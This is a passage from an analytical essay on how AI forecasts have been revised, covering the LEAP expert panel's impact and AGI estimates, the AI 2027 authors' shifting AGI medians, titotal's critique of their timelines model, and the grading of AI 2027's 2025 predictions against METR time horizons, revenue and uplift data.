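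Individual answers moved in both directions, which the averages don't show. About 15% of participants raised their expected level by more than one point, and 11% lowered it by more than one. If those percentages describe the 264, about 40 people made a large move up and 29 a large move down. Chance alone would produce a difference that large more than a fifth of the time. The people who moved down had seen the same nine months of AI news as those who moved up. Some probably interpreted it differently, and others may have given a rough answer both times.

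The superforecasters moved about twice as far as the experts, and the gap between the two groups fell from 0.36 to 0.17. This looks like a reasonable correction, since the superforecasters had started lower and had the worse record on AI in 2022. It may also be partly imitation, because the institute publishes each wave's results and panelists can compare answers. The public can see the same results, though, and the gap between the public and the superforecasters doubled from 0.32 to 0.64.

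Experts also agreed more on which level was most likely. The share who chose level 8 rose from 38% to 53%. Among superforecasters, the most common choice moved from level 7 to level 8. This suggests less disagreement, although it counts only the level each person considered most likely, not the probabilities they gave the other levels.

The institute doesn't attribute the rise to a particular event in its summary. The reasons panelists gave in 2025 may help explain why it was small. Those who expected a large impact argued that AI adds to intelligence itself and is spreading faster than earlier technologies. Those who expected less pointed to shortages of energy and chips, and to the decades that computers and the internet took to change daily life. Better benchmark scores are little evidence that AI will change daily life any faster.

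Some panelists do react to single announcements. On another 2025 question, about difficult mathematics, one expert said they had become significantly more optimistic after an OpenAI researcher announced that GPT-5 had produced a new mathematical result.

### The AGI dates

The panel first answered the AGI question in Wave 8, so its dates are not a revision, despite the title of the institute's post. Panelists estimated the probability that most LEAP panelists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and the likely year if they do. AGI here means a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

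The median expert gave an 80% chance that this will happen before 2100. Assuming it does, the experts' median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, and their median year was 2047.

The 2050 figure leaves out the 20% chance that the panel doesn't agree this century. For someone who holds exactly the median expert's views, the overall chance of AGI by a given year is 0.8 times the conditional chance, meaning the chance if the panel does agree this century. The overall chance reaches 50% when the conditional chance reaches 62.5%. That is halfway between the conditional chances for 2050 and 2065, which puts the date at about 2057.

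The superforecasters' 2047 and the tournament's 2060 rest on different definitions and come from partly different people, and the newer date is conditional, so the 13-year difference can't be read as a revision. Only a repeat of the Wave 8 question will show how the panel revises its AGI dates. The median of 2050 was 24 years away, which fits the old habit of predicting dates 15 to 25 years ahead, so it will be worth checking whether the median stays at 2050 as the years pass.

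### Short-range forecasts that can already be checked

Wave 8 respondents also forecast METR's time horizon at 80% reliability, which stood at 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The median forecast for the end of 2026 was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, which reached 3 hours 6 minutes. That already exceeded the public's median forecast and covered more than four-fifths of the rise the median expert had expected by the end of the year.

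The experts' longer-range forecast is hard to reconcile with their shorter-range one. A rise from 1.5 to 3.4 hours by December implies a doubling about every seven months, which matches METR's original trend. Reaching eight hours takes only 1.2 more doublings, but the median expert didn't expect that until 2030, which implies at least 29 months per doubling. Many experts seem to have answered the two questions separately, though some may have had a reason to expect a sharp slowdown. The superforecasters' median of 2028 is more consistent with their forecast for 2026.

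A similar miss had occurred a few months before. In Wave 4, which ran from 20 November to 20 December 2025, the median expert forecast a best score of 14% in 2026 on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* connected this error with the ones from 2022. A reader replied that the test had only 15 problems. GPT-5.2 solved five of them, but earlier models had solved three between them, so the advance was smaller than the scores suggest.

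### Later waves

The reported results of the next two waves don't include a repeat of the impact or AGI question. Wave 9, in May and June 2026, covered risks, and experts and superforecasters again gave similar answers. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 AI will cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. The median superforecaster said 70% and the median member of the public 35%. The institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* describes Wave 10, which took place in June and July and covered health, wealth and happiness.

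In both waves, panelists gave many forecasts separately for slow and rapid AI progress, which will make later revisions easier to interpret. In Wave 9, the median expert put the chance of an AI catastrophe killing more than 10% of humanity by 2100 at 2% if progress to 2030 is slow and 10% if it is rapid. If the panel's overall estimate of that risk rose in a later survey while these two figures stayed the same, the panelists would have changed their minds about how fast AI is advancing, not about how dangerous a given pace would be.

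## The AI 2027 authors in 2025: dates move later

Between summer 2025 and spring 2026, LEAP's experts came to expect slightly more from AI. In contrast, the two main forecasters behind *AI 2027* moved their median dates for AGI later between April 2025 and January 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo by about two and a half years and Eli Lifland by about three and a half.

*AI 2027* was the first major release of the AI Futures Project, a new nonprofit, according to the group's *About Us* page. It follows a fictional company, OpenBrain, whose AI becomes a superhuman coder in March 2027 and superintelligent later that year. Lifland said on AXRP that the team wrote it because they knew of no good scenario that tried to follow events all the way through.

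### What the authors believed in April 2025

At publication, Kokotajlo still considered 2027 the single most likely year, but his median was 2028 and Lifland's was 2031. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, co-author Scott Alexander suggested treating the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario", meaning one faster than about four in five of the futures the team considered possible.

In a footnote on the scenario's front page, the authors wrote that their medians were somewhat later than the story's dates and called the story "something like our mode". A team member pointed this out in the comments on *analyzing a critique of the ai 2027 timeline forecasts*, but recalled that the footnote didn't give Kokotajlo's median.

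The supporting research gave figures for the superhuman coder (SC) rather than AGI. Lifland's all-things-considered median was 2030, his co-author Nikola Jurkovic's was 2028, and three professional forecasters from FutureSearch had a combined median of 2033. Lifland and the FutureSearch group both put the 90th percentile after 2050. These forecasts assumed no major catastrophe, no deliberate slowdown and no serious supply chain disruption.

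### The two series of AGI medians

In January 2026 the AI Futures Project published a history of both men's AGI medians.

| Date | Kokotajlo's median | Reason for the change, or basis for the figure |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | About 2070 | Worked out later from a 30% chance of human-level AI by 2040 |
| Early 2020 | About 2050 | Worked out later, after he raised the 30% to 40% |
| November 2020 | 2030 | No reason given |
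| August 2021 | 2029 | No reason given; he recalled the figure later |
| December 2022 | 2027 | No reason given, but he had joined OpenAI |
| February 2025 | 2028 | Lifland and Jurkovic's "benchmarks and gaps" argument, and smaller gains from pretraining (a model's initial training on huge amounts of data) |
| August 2025 | End of 2029 | A conversation with Ryan Greenblatt after GPT-5 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | Progress somewhat slower than in the scenario |
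| January 2026 | December 2030 | The team's new model |

| Date | Lifland's median | Reason for the change, or basis for the figure |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2060 | He thought people drawn to AI were biased towards early dates |
| July 2022 | 2050 | He had badly underestimated progress on MATH and MMLU |
| January 2024 | 2038 | Not remembered exactly; probably GPT-4, and perhaps Ajeya Cotra's move to earlier dates |
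| Mid-2024 | 2035 | Not remembered; partly time spent with people who expected AGI sooner |
| December 2024 | 2032 | Early results from his timelines model, and higher RE-Bench scores than he expected |
| April 2025 | 2031 | The two finished versions of that model |
| July 2025 | 2033 | Corrections to the model, and "downlift" (AI help that slows people down) |
| November 2025 | 2035 | Early results from the new model |
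| January 2026 | January 2035 | The finished new model |

The largest revisions are the least well documented. Kokotajlo's median moved 20 years earlier during 2020, when GPT-3 came out, but the history gives no reason, and the later figure was for his "point of no return" rather than AGI. Lifland's median moved 12 years earlier between July 2022 and January 2024, and he no longer knows exactly why. He recalled his 2021 figure later, and his 2021 and 2022 figures were both for transformative AI. The history also lists Kokotajlo as joining OpenAI in early 2022 in one entry and in late 2022 in another.

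The entries from 2025 are much better documented, though still approximate. When a forecaster named only a year, Lifland assumed the middle of that year. His own last revision, from "2035" to January 2035, therefore counts as a move half a year earlier.

### How the first model worked

The team based the scenario's date on Kokotajlo's median before Lifland and Jurkovic had finished a model that could support it. Their *Timelines Forecast* contained two models of when a company would have a superhuman coder (SC).

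The simpler one, called time-horizon extension, extrapolated METR's time horizon at 80% reliability, starting from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 15 minutes. Lifland thought an SC would need to do six months of real work reliably, but he raised the requirement to ten years on METR's tasks because those tasks are tidier than real work and METR's human testers were neither the best engineers nor familiar with the code. His 80% range for this requirement was one month to 1,200 years. A reader of the AI Futures Project blog argued that ten years was about the most one person could do, since an engineer with a 40-year career might spend a quarter of it on software engineering.

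Going from 15 minutes to ten working years takes just over 16 doublings. At Lifland's median of 4.5 months per doubling, that is about six years. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, it is about three. Lifland and Jurkovic then added four months for making the AI fast and cheap enough, and subtracted about a month because companies have better models internally than they release. Counting from March 2025, the SC would arrive in mid-2031 with steady doublings or mid-2028 with accelerating ones.

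But with these settings the model's dates were September 2028 and January 2027. The rest of the difference, almost three years in one case and a year and a half in the other, came from assuming that AI would speed up AI research along the way. Much of the later argument about the model concerned this assumption.

The second model, benchmarks and gaps, started with the date when AI would score 1.5 on RE-Bench, which Lifland and Jurkovic took to be roughly the level of the best humans. The forecasters then estimated how many months of progress, at the 2024 pace, it would take to get from there to an SC. Lifland's median was 18 months for handling month-long tasks, three for working in large codebases, six for working without ready-made feedback, and about seven for speed and cost. Including three smaller gaps, his medians added up to about 43 months and FutureSearch's to about 75. This difference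 helps explain why the same model gave a median of 2028 with his estimates and 2032 with theirs.

| Median date for an SC | Lifland, April 2025 | Lifland, May 2025 version | Jurkovic, April 2025 | FutureSearch, April 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time-horizon extension | 2027 | 2029 | 2027 | – |
| Benchmarks and gaps | 2028 | 2030 | 2027 | 2032 |
| All-things-considered | 2030 | – | 2028 | 2033 |

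Lifland's own forecast was later than those of both his models because he thought that the models might be wrong and that the factors they left out would probably cause delays.

### titotal's critique

In June 2025 a physicist who writes online as titotal published "A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models", a long examination of the models' equations and code. The AI 2027 authors replied briefly at the time and at length in December, in the AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*.

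#### The error in the speed-up

titotal ran the model backwards from 2025 and found that it implied AI had *slowed* research a few years before. A factor of 1 means that AI has no effect on the speed of research, and in the past the model's factor fell below 1. This contradicted the authors' own estimates.

The cause was a mistake in how the code filled in the values between the present and the SC. Let $m_0$ be the speed-up today (about 1.1), $m_1$ the speed-up when an SC arrives (8.5 in Lifland's estimate), and $u$ the fraction of the way there. The code calculated

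$$m(u) = m_0\left(\frac{m_1}{m_0}\right)^{u}$$

but Lifland had meant to apply this to the part of the speed-up above 1:

$$m(u) = 1 + (m_0-1)\left(\frac{m_1-1}{m_0-1}\right)^{u}$$

Halfway to an SC, the code's formula gives a speed-up of 3.06 instead of the intended 1.87. The model therefore had AI accelerating research far too early. Correcting the formula moved the median SC date in the time-horizon model later by about nine months. It also removed the impossible values for the past, since the intended formula can't fall below 1.

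The team had fixed other problems by then, including some that another critic, Peter Johnson, had found. Together the corrections moved the model's median with Lifland's settings from August 2027 to November 2029, and lowered the chance of an SC by the end of 2027 from about 55% to about 30%. The team paid each critic $500.

Lifland had first told titotal that the criticisms weren't enough to move the team's overall median significantly. He later added that they plausibly would, and in July he moved his AGI median from 2031 to 2033, partly because of the corrections. That shift was smaller than the 27-month change in the model, which fits with the idea that he had already allowed for errors.

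#### The curve that reaches infinity

titotal objected most strongly to the accelerating version of the time-horizon trend. If the first doubling takes time $T_1$ and each later one takes $d$ times as long as the one before, with $d$ below 1, the horizon becomes infinite after

$$T_\infty = \frac{T_1}{1-d}$$

With the April settings this is $4.5/0.1 = 45$ months. The starting horizon isn't in the formula, so the result would be the same even if today's AI could only do tasks that take people a few nanoseconds.

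Lifland answered that anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also lengthen the first doubling, because the speed of doubling depends on how capable AI already is. That is a reasonable defence of the curve, but it makes the forecast depend heavily on $d$, for which there is very little data. When Lifland estimated the difficulty of longer tasks without looking at what his answers implied, he got a $d$ of about 0.93 for growth from hours to weeks and about 0.7 from weeks to years. The team chose 0.92 for its next model. With a first doubling of 4.5 months, the horizon would become infinite after 56 months if $d$ is 0.92 and after 15 months if it is 0.7.

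The authors concluded that they should have given acceleration a higher probability than their original 45%. One of their arguments is that an AI better than people at tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon, which steady doublings could never reach in a finite time. In April, Lifland and Jurkovic had doubted that this followed from METR's definition, because an AI could beat people at every length and still fail more often as tasks got longer, which would leave it with a finite horizon. By December the team was using a stricter definition, in which the AI gets time and computing power in proportion to what people need, and considered an infinite horizon likely.

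Their other argument is that very long tasks mostly need the same skills, such as planning and noticing mistakes, so an AI that can handle a one-year project should find a two-year project only slightly harder. Both arguments make eventual acceleration plausible but give little indication of when it would start. Lifland's intuition was that it would become substantial at task lengths between weeks and months. The authors agreed with titotal that the recent speed-up in METR's data was weak evidence for acceleration.

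They had argued that acceleration was even stronger than it looked because companies now release models sooner after training them, but they withdrew that argument entirely. The shorter delay makes the trend look too steep, since the older models existed well before their release dates.

#### The presentation

titotal also complained that the published material looked more rigorous than it was. The write-up fitted a curve to RE-Bench scores, for example, but the simulation used the forecasters' own dates for reaching 1.5. The authors replied that they had given their reasons for departing from the curve, but agreed that this wasn't fully clear and rewrote the passage.

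The team conceded more about a graph of time horizons on the scenario's website, which readers could easily mistake for the model's output. Lifland had drawn a simplified curve because he ran out of time to plot a real simulation, and the code for the curve had its own bug. Kokotajlo and Alexander had publicly compared new AI models with this curve and said the results seemed to fit, although Kokotajlo warned that it was "way too early to call". The team apologised and added that the curve was higher in 2025 than a typical run of the model, so a correct graph would have made the new results look like stronger support for early dates.

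Lifland and titotal disagreed more fundamentally about whether people should use such models at all. titotal advised against basing life decisions on them and recommended plans that work under extreme uncertainty. Lifland replied that someone deciding whether to go to law school has to make some guess about AGI, because the degree's benefits come years later. He preferred a flawed model plus judgment to judgment alone. This reply doesn't address titotal's criticism that much of this particular model was judgment expressed as code. In a disclaimer added to the original forecast in December 2025, the authors wrote that it "relies substantially on intuitive judgment".

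### Greenblatt and Kokotajlo after GPT-5

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research published *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) within weeks of OpenAI's release of GPT-5 in August 2025. He lowered his probability that AI could fully automate AI research by the start of 2029 from about 25% to 15%, but lowered his probability for the start of 2033 only from about 50% to 45%.

METR's data showed progress speeding up in 2025, with time horizons doubling about every 135 days, compared with 185 days in 2024 and 210 historically. Greenblatt still moved his dates later because he had thought there was a good chance of much faster progress. At the start of the year, he could imagine AI reaching an eight-hour horizon at 50% reliability by August, as companies greatly expanded reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. GPT-5's horizon was a little over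 two hours. He also suspected that much of the year's speed-up was a one-time jump from o3.

He calculated that a date before 2029 would probably require an AI that could do month-long tasks with 80% reliability by the start of 2028. To get there, the length of tasks AI could do would have to double every 96 days on average. He expected each doubling to take about 170 days and gave the faster pace a 25% chance. Even at that pace, he thought it would probably take well over a year to get from those benchmark tasks to automating all research engineering, and another three to 18 months to automate the rest of AI research.

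He based the revision on eight months of results from several models, including GPT-5. One reader asked whether he was reacting too much to GPT-5, since OpenAI might have designed it to be cheap rather than as capable as possible. That would be a good objection if GPT-5 had been his only evidence. The revision mostly removed the possibility of a sudden jump in 2025, which hadn't happened, and his forecast for 2033 hardly moved. He later raised the 15% to a little under 30% in Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*.

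Kokotajlo talked to Greenblatt about the post, recommended it, and said he agreed with its direction. His own median moved from 2028 to the end of 2029. They still differed on how soon accelerating growth would matter. Kokotajlo gave about a 35% chance that, before AI could do month-long tasks, it would make doublings at least twice as fast as Greenblatt's 170 days, while Greenblatt gave 10% to 15%. The conversation may have improved Kokotajlo's forecast, but it also means his revision and Greenblatt's aren't independent readings of GPT-5.

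### The December 2025 model

On 31 December, the team replaced its old models with the AI Futures Model, which covers the whole path from present-day AI to superintelligence. The new model still extrapolates METR's time horizons, but it plots them against "effective compute" rather than time. Effective compute combines computing power and software efficiency, so forecast progress can slow down if the supply of chips, money or researchers grows more slowly.

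The first stage ends with an Automated Coder (AC), and the second with a Superhuman AI Researcher, which also has research taste. In the third, AI does all the research and improves itself. This improvement speeds up if the AI's taste improves faster than new ideas become harder to find, and slows down otherwise.

With Lifland's median settings, the old time-horizon model predicted a superhuman coder (SC) in January 2027 if growth accelerated and September 2028 if it didn't. The new model predicted one in December 2031, which matches the three-to-five-year delay that the team announced. The AI Futures Project broke down the five-year difference from the January 2027 forecast, which is the closer comparison because the new model also assumes accelerating growth.

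| Change to the model | Effect on the SC date | New evidence about AI? |
|---|---|---|
| 80% time horizons grew more slowly than expected | 0.6 years later | Yes |
| Other settings, mostly about time horizons | About 0.4 years later | Possibly in part |
| AI speeds up research less before an SC exists | About 2 years later | Mostly no |
| Slower growth in computing power and staff | About 1 year later | Possibly in part |
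| Research also needs computing power for experiments | About 1 year later | No |

The two-year item combines two mistakes. The old model assumed that if AI permanently doubled the output of software researchers, software would permanently improve twice as fast. But researchers use up the easier ideas first, so the same extra effort achieves less and less. The old model also overestimated AI's effect on research in the years before an SC. About half of that overestimate came from the bug that titotal found, and the rest came from the intended formula, which was more optimistic than the new model.

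The later stages are also slower in the new model. In the old model, once a superhuman coder (SC) existed, each doubling of AI's research speed-up took about 0.7 times as long as the one before. In the new model's median case, each doubling would take 20% longer than the one before if only research taste improved. In 38% of simulations, the doublings still got faster.

Both men adjusted the model's output. Lifland moved its AC date about a year and a half later, to mid-2032, with a 10% chance by mid-2027 and a 90% chance by 2085. He moved its date for TED-AI, the team's version of AGI, a year and a half earlier, to the start of 2035, because he expected AI to also speed up chip production and the wider economy, two effects the model left out.

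Kokotajlo kept his model's median but widened the distribution in both directions, with 9% by the end of 2026 and 6% for no AGI by 2050. He still felt that an AC was at most five years away, but he thought this intuition was probably wrong and said he was mostly following the model. With his settings, the model gave an AC in about 2029, or 2034 if he replaced accelerating growth with steady exponential growth. He also had private information that pointed to earlier dates. He planned to review it within one to three months and expected the review to shorten his timelines.

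METR published a simpler model in February 2026, with a median of late 2032 for automating more than 99% of AI research and development. The model didn't require AI to fully automate coding or reach superhuman research taste, which suggests that dates in the early 2030s don't depend on those assumptions. But it was based on the AI Futures Model, so it is a limited check on those dates.

### How much of the shift came from the world

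Only 0.6 of the five years in the breakdown, or 12%, is clearly a response to new evidence. The share rises to 40% if all the changed settings and the slower growth in computing power and staff also count as evidence. At least three of the five years came from repairing the model.

Even the 0.6 years may be too high, because the calculation used only 80% time horizons and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had recently done well on 50% time horizons. Fixing a model can also move its dates earlier. The team believes correcting some badly wrong settings in an earlier model by Tom Davidson would move that model's median for transformative AI from about 2040 to about 2030.

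These shares apply to one model with Lifland's settings, and the authors' own beliefs changed for a different mix of reasons. Lifland moved his AGI median later by two years in July, because of the model's corrections and downlift, and by another two in November, because of the new model's early results. Downlift is the only one of his stated reasons that is evidence about AI, so most of his change came from repairs to the modeling.

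Kokotajlo's successive forecasts suggest a larger role for events. About a year and a half of his delay came in August, after GPT-5, and another half year came in November, when he said that progress was somewhat slower than in the scenario. Only the remaining half year is clearly due to the new model. By his stated reasons, about four-fifths of his shift since April was a response to events. That is probably an overestimate, because Greenblatt had influenced the August revision and the new model was already producing results by November.

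The two men moved their dates later by similar amounts, but mostly for different reasons. Progress was slower than in *AI 2027*, which was real evidence for later dates. The team later put the pace on its quantitative measures at roughly 65% of the scenario's. But slower progress than the scenario's explains only part of the delay, especially for Lifland, and METR's trend was faster in 2025 than in earlier years.

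### The January 2026 headlines

The new model attracted press coverage within days. The Guardian's headline was "Leading AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity", and Inc reported that an expert who had "predicted AI would end humanity in 2027" was changing his timeline. The Independent, the Daily Mirror and the Washington Post also covered the story.

The AI Futures Project's clarification that month listed three kinds of error in articles. Some implied that the authors had been confident about 2027. Some compared the scenario's date, which was a mode, with a new median or the result of a single run of the new model at its median settings. Others attributed the dates on the model's website to Kokotajlo, although the site displayed Lifland's settings by default and Lifland expected everything later than Kokotajlo did.

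The headlines correctly reported that Kokotajlo's date had moved, but the comparison exaggerated the change. His AGI median had moved from 2028 to December 2030. Starting from 2027 instead adds a year to the delay, and treating Lifland's settings as Kokotajlo's adds more.

The team accepted some of the blame because it hadn't prominently displayed its old medians or its new mode. The title added to the confusion, since people who knew only the year in it could easily mistake the mode for a prediction. In November 2025, the team had added a note to the website explaining that 2027 was the authors' most likely year and that their medians were later. After the articles appeared, it also changed the model's default display to Kokotajlo's settings. By April 2026 the team's figures were out of date again, because both men had started to move their forecasts earlier.

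## Grading AI 2027: how fast is reality compared with the scenario?

By January 2026, when newspapers were reporting a delay, the dates for all of *AI 2027*'s predictions about 2025 had passed. Lifland and Kokotajlo graded them on 12 February, using results up to the end of 2025. They also meant the grading as a forecasting method. A forecaster writes a detailed scenario, later measures how fast events are progressing compared with it, and shifts its remaining dates to match.

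### The pace multiplier

Lifland and Kokotajlo graded 15 numerical predictions. For each one, they estimated a pace multiplier, the speed of real progress divided by the speed in the scenario. If a company takes eight months to reach a revenue that took four months in the scenario, the multiplier is 0.5.

They then averaged the predictions within each category and averaged the categories, which gave between 58% and 66%, depending on the type of average. They summarised this as roughly 65%. Treating all 15 predictions equally gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. Computing power explains much of the difference, because seven of the 15 predictions concern it and it mostly grew at the predicted pace.

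Lifland and Kokotajlo preferred the category figure because they are less sure what abilities a given amount of computing power will produce, and they can track abilities directly. That is a good reason, and the choice lowered their grade. But they published the weights with the results, and another defensible choice would have raised the grade by almost 20 points.

| Metric | In the scenario | In reality | Pace |
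|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (real software issues) | 85% by mid-2025, from 72% | 74.5% | About 0.2 of the predicted rise |
| METR's 80% time horizon | A path to a superhuman coder in March 2027 | – | 0.66 or 1.04, depending on the curve |
| Leading company's annualized revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion | About 1.16 |
| Leading company's valuation | $500 billion in June 2025 | $500 billion in October 2025 | 0.44 |
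| Uplift in AI software research | – | The authors' own estimate | 0.17 |
| Computing power | – | – | Mostly on pace |

The grades for valuation and uplift come from comments on the newsletter Second Thoughts. Lifland wrote there that revenue and valuation averaged 80%, which, given the valuation grade, implies about 116% for revenue.

The SWE-bench grade depends on which score is used. Lifland and Kokotajlo used the 74.5% scored by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, a gain of 2.5 points against the predicted 13. *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025), an outside grading from October, credited the same model with 80%, a gain of eight points, apparently because it allowed several parallel attempts at each problem. Forecasters in the survey that Epoch AI analysed also overestimated performance on this benchmark.

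The grade for METR's time horizon depends on which curve is used for comparison. Real horizons grew at 0.66 of the pace on the graph that the team first published, which contained an error. They grew at 1.04 of the pace in a typical run of the April 2025 model that ends with a superhuman coder in March 2027. The faulty graph is the fairer test of what the team told the public, because it is the one readers saw in 2025. The model's curve is better for judging whether progress is on track for the scenario's dates, but only if the model was right about how long the horizons need to be. That curve puts the 80% horizon at about three working weeks by the end of 2026. A path that the team built by hand in its newer model to match the speed of *AI 2027* reaches about a year by then, roughly 17 times as long.

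Revenue and valuation are easier to observe, but valuation moves in jumps because companies raise money only occasionally. A few months after the grading, Lifland said valuations were about on trend with the scenario's $1 trillion for April 2026, based on prices in private markets. A reader who trusted only official figures put OpenAI at $852 billion.

The largest training run may be an exception to the good results on computing power. Lifland and Kokotajlo's best guess was that no company had done a substantially bigger run than the one for GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, but they were very unsure because companies disclose so little.

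### Why uplift scored 17%

Uplift had the lowest grade of these metrics and arguably matters most, since the scenario's fast ending depends on AI speeding up its own development. Second Thoughts made this objection to the 65% figure, which it said came mainly from metrics such as benchmark scores and data center construction. Kokotajlo replied that uplift had risen at about the expected rate. The team had lowered its estimate of where uplift stood in April 2025, so its estimates were below the scenario's throughout.

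Some invented figures show how this can happen. A forecaster estimates uplift at 1.2 and predicts it will reach 1.5 in a year. A year later, the forecaster estimates it at 1.25 but now thinks the starting value was 1.0. Uplift has therefore risen by 17% of the predicted 0.3 if measured from the original starting value, and by 83% if measured from the corrected one. The 17% figure mixes a one-time downward correction to the starting value with the speed of progress, so using it to stretch every later date would exaggerate the delay. Ignoring the correction would understate the delay.

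#### METR's trial of developers

The team had revised its starting estimate partly because of a METR trial that came out three months after the scenario. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 programmers who regularly worked on large, well-known open-source projects. The programmers listed 246 real tasks of about two hours each and estimated how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then randomly allowed or prohibited AI for each task. Because the programmers had defined the tasks in advance, they couldn't appear more productive just by writing longer code or splitting up their work.

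The measure was the change in average completion time:

$$S = \frac{\text{average time with AI allowed}}{\text{average time without AI}} - 1$$

The programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and machine learning experts expected 38%. The tasks instead took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39% longer), which corresponds to an uplift of about 0.84. Afterwards the programmers still believed AI had saved them 20% of their time.

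The slowdown may not apply to AI companies. These programmers had worked on their projects for five years on average, which had over a million lines of code and strict quality standards. Only 44% had used the main AI tool, the code editor Cursor, before the study. Becker and colleagues warned against concluding that AI is useless in other settings. Their finding that people misjudge their own uplift is more relevant to the grading, since most estimates of uplift inside AI companies rely on what staff report.

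In a February follow-up, METR (2026) reported on a second experiment with 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. The ten who had taken part in the first trial took 18% less time with AI, and the new recruits took 4% less. Both confidence intervals included zero. METR considers the results unreliable and thinks they probably understate the time saved, because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to join, and 30% to 50% of those surveyed said they didn't submit some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. The study also paid $50 an hour instead of $150, which probably made people choosier.

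Surveys avoid that problem but rely again on unreliable self-reports. In May, METR (2026) published a survey of 349 technical workers, whose median estimate was that AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026. METR's trial had measured a slowdown in a period that included March 2025, though for different people and with a different measure. METR's own staff, who knew about the trial, reported lower gains than any other group. METR also looked closely at seven people who claimed gains of tenfold or more. It could inspect the work of two, and concluded that both were exaggerating.

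A third approach estimates uplift from output. Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculated that this implies an uplift of more than 2 for Anthropic's researchers from coding agents alone, if the code is as good and as concise as before. Others at METR disagree.

In the scenario, uplift in AI software research reaches 1.9 by the end of 2026. Anthropic's staff reported a median coding uplift of 2, but in February Lifland and Kokotajlo thought the real figure for research was far lower, because research also has to wait for computing power to run experiments. In August, Lifland and colleagues cited Ryan Greenblatt's private estimate of a 1.7 uplift in AI research labour. Progress would speed up by less, since it also depends on computing power.

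### From a pace to a date

In the scenario, AI goes from fully automating coding to superintelligence between January and December 2027, which is 21 to 33 months after publication. If reality moves at a constant pace $p$, an event that comes $m$ months after April 2025 in the scenario really comes after

$$\frac{m}{p} \text{ months}$$

At 65%, the 21 months become about 32 and the 33 months become about 51. The takeoff then runs from late 2027 to mid-2029.

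| Pace | Takeoff begins | Takeoff ends |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | March 2028 | November 2029 |
| 65% | December 2027 | June 2029 |
| 75% | August 2027 | December 2028 |
| 84% | May 2027 | July 2028 |
| 90% | March 2027 | April 2028 |

Moving from 60% to 75% brings the start forward by 7 months and the end by 11. The choice between the category average (65%) and the median of individual predictions (84%) matters about as much.

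Lifland and Kokotajlo adjusted the simple conversion because they expected computing power and research staff to grow more slowly in the coming years. They set up their AI Futures Model to match the stretched dates and then added the slowdown, which moved the takeoff to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. This start was still earlier than either man's median for full coding automation at the time.

### The grades rise in summer 2026

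In July 2026, the two added a note to the February post saying that new data and a preliminary analysis put the pace at about 75% of the scenario's. On 16 August, Lifland and colleagues published a fuller regrading that gave 70% to 90%, depending on the metrics and the type of average. They calculated that at 75%, the Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027.

Part of the increase was real, because revenue had pulled further ahead of the scenario and valuations had caught up. But the set of predictions had also changed. Lifland and colleagues dropped the benchmark predictions for mid-2025 and the computing predictions for late 2025 because those were old, and left out the budget of the scenario's leading Chinese company because they had too little data. They also split uplift into two grades, one for publicly available AI and one for companies' internal AI.

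Dropping predictions whose dates have passed makes sense for measuring current speed, but it also removes the SWE-bench miss. Removing a bad early result raises the average even if nothing in the world has changed, so not all of the rise from 65% to 75% reflects faster progress. The regrading could have separated the two effects by also reporting the new average for the February set.

The largest error in August was about public attention to AI, which had hardly risen in the survey that the scenario used. Lifland and colleagues wondered whether the survey was a poor measure, because AI seemed far more prominent to them than a year before. One reader trusted the survey more than their impression, because people who work on AI mostly meet others who care about it. Another argument, which the authors found reasonable, was that public attention should be left out of the average because it doesn't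 affect how fast AI improves. Doing so would have raised the grade again.

### The qualitative verdicts

Lifland and Kokotajlo also went through the scenario's descriptions of 2025 and found most of them on pace. AI agents appeared as personal assistants that book trips and struggle to attract users. Coding agents started to work more like employees, although people gave them instructions through Slack or Teams less than the scenario suggests. Some of the descriptions were easy to get right. The authors acknowledged that the account of how companies train a model to follow a written specification was already true when the scenario came out.

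The AI Futures Project found that AI 2027 clearly overestimated the leading company's advantage. In the scenario, the fictional company OpenBrain is three to nine months ahead of its rivals, but the real lead among the top American companies was two months at most. A reader pointed out another miss, that companies now release their best models soon after finishing them instead of using them internally for months. The AI Futures Project agreed and said its post should have mentioned this.

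Lifland and Kokotajlo graded the prediction about biological weapons more generously than the evidence supported. They called it on track because OpenAI and Anthropic had both raised their official risk levels. A reader objected that Anthropic had said only that it couldn't rule out the need for stronger safeguards, and that the underlying studies were mostly about help for novices. There was much less evidence that AI helped with laboratory work or helped experts get past the hardest steps.

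By August the authors could also check the scenario's predictions for the first half of 2026. They thought the early-2026 section, "Coding Automation", was very accurate. The mid-2026 section, "China Wakes Up", was much less accurate. In it, the Chinese government merges the country's AI projects and gives them priority for computing power. The authors believed they would have heard if this had happened. They still found the estimate that China is about six months behind basically right, since one index of AI capabilities showed a gap of about four months.

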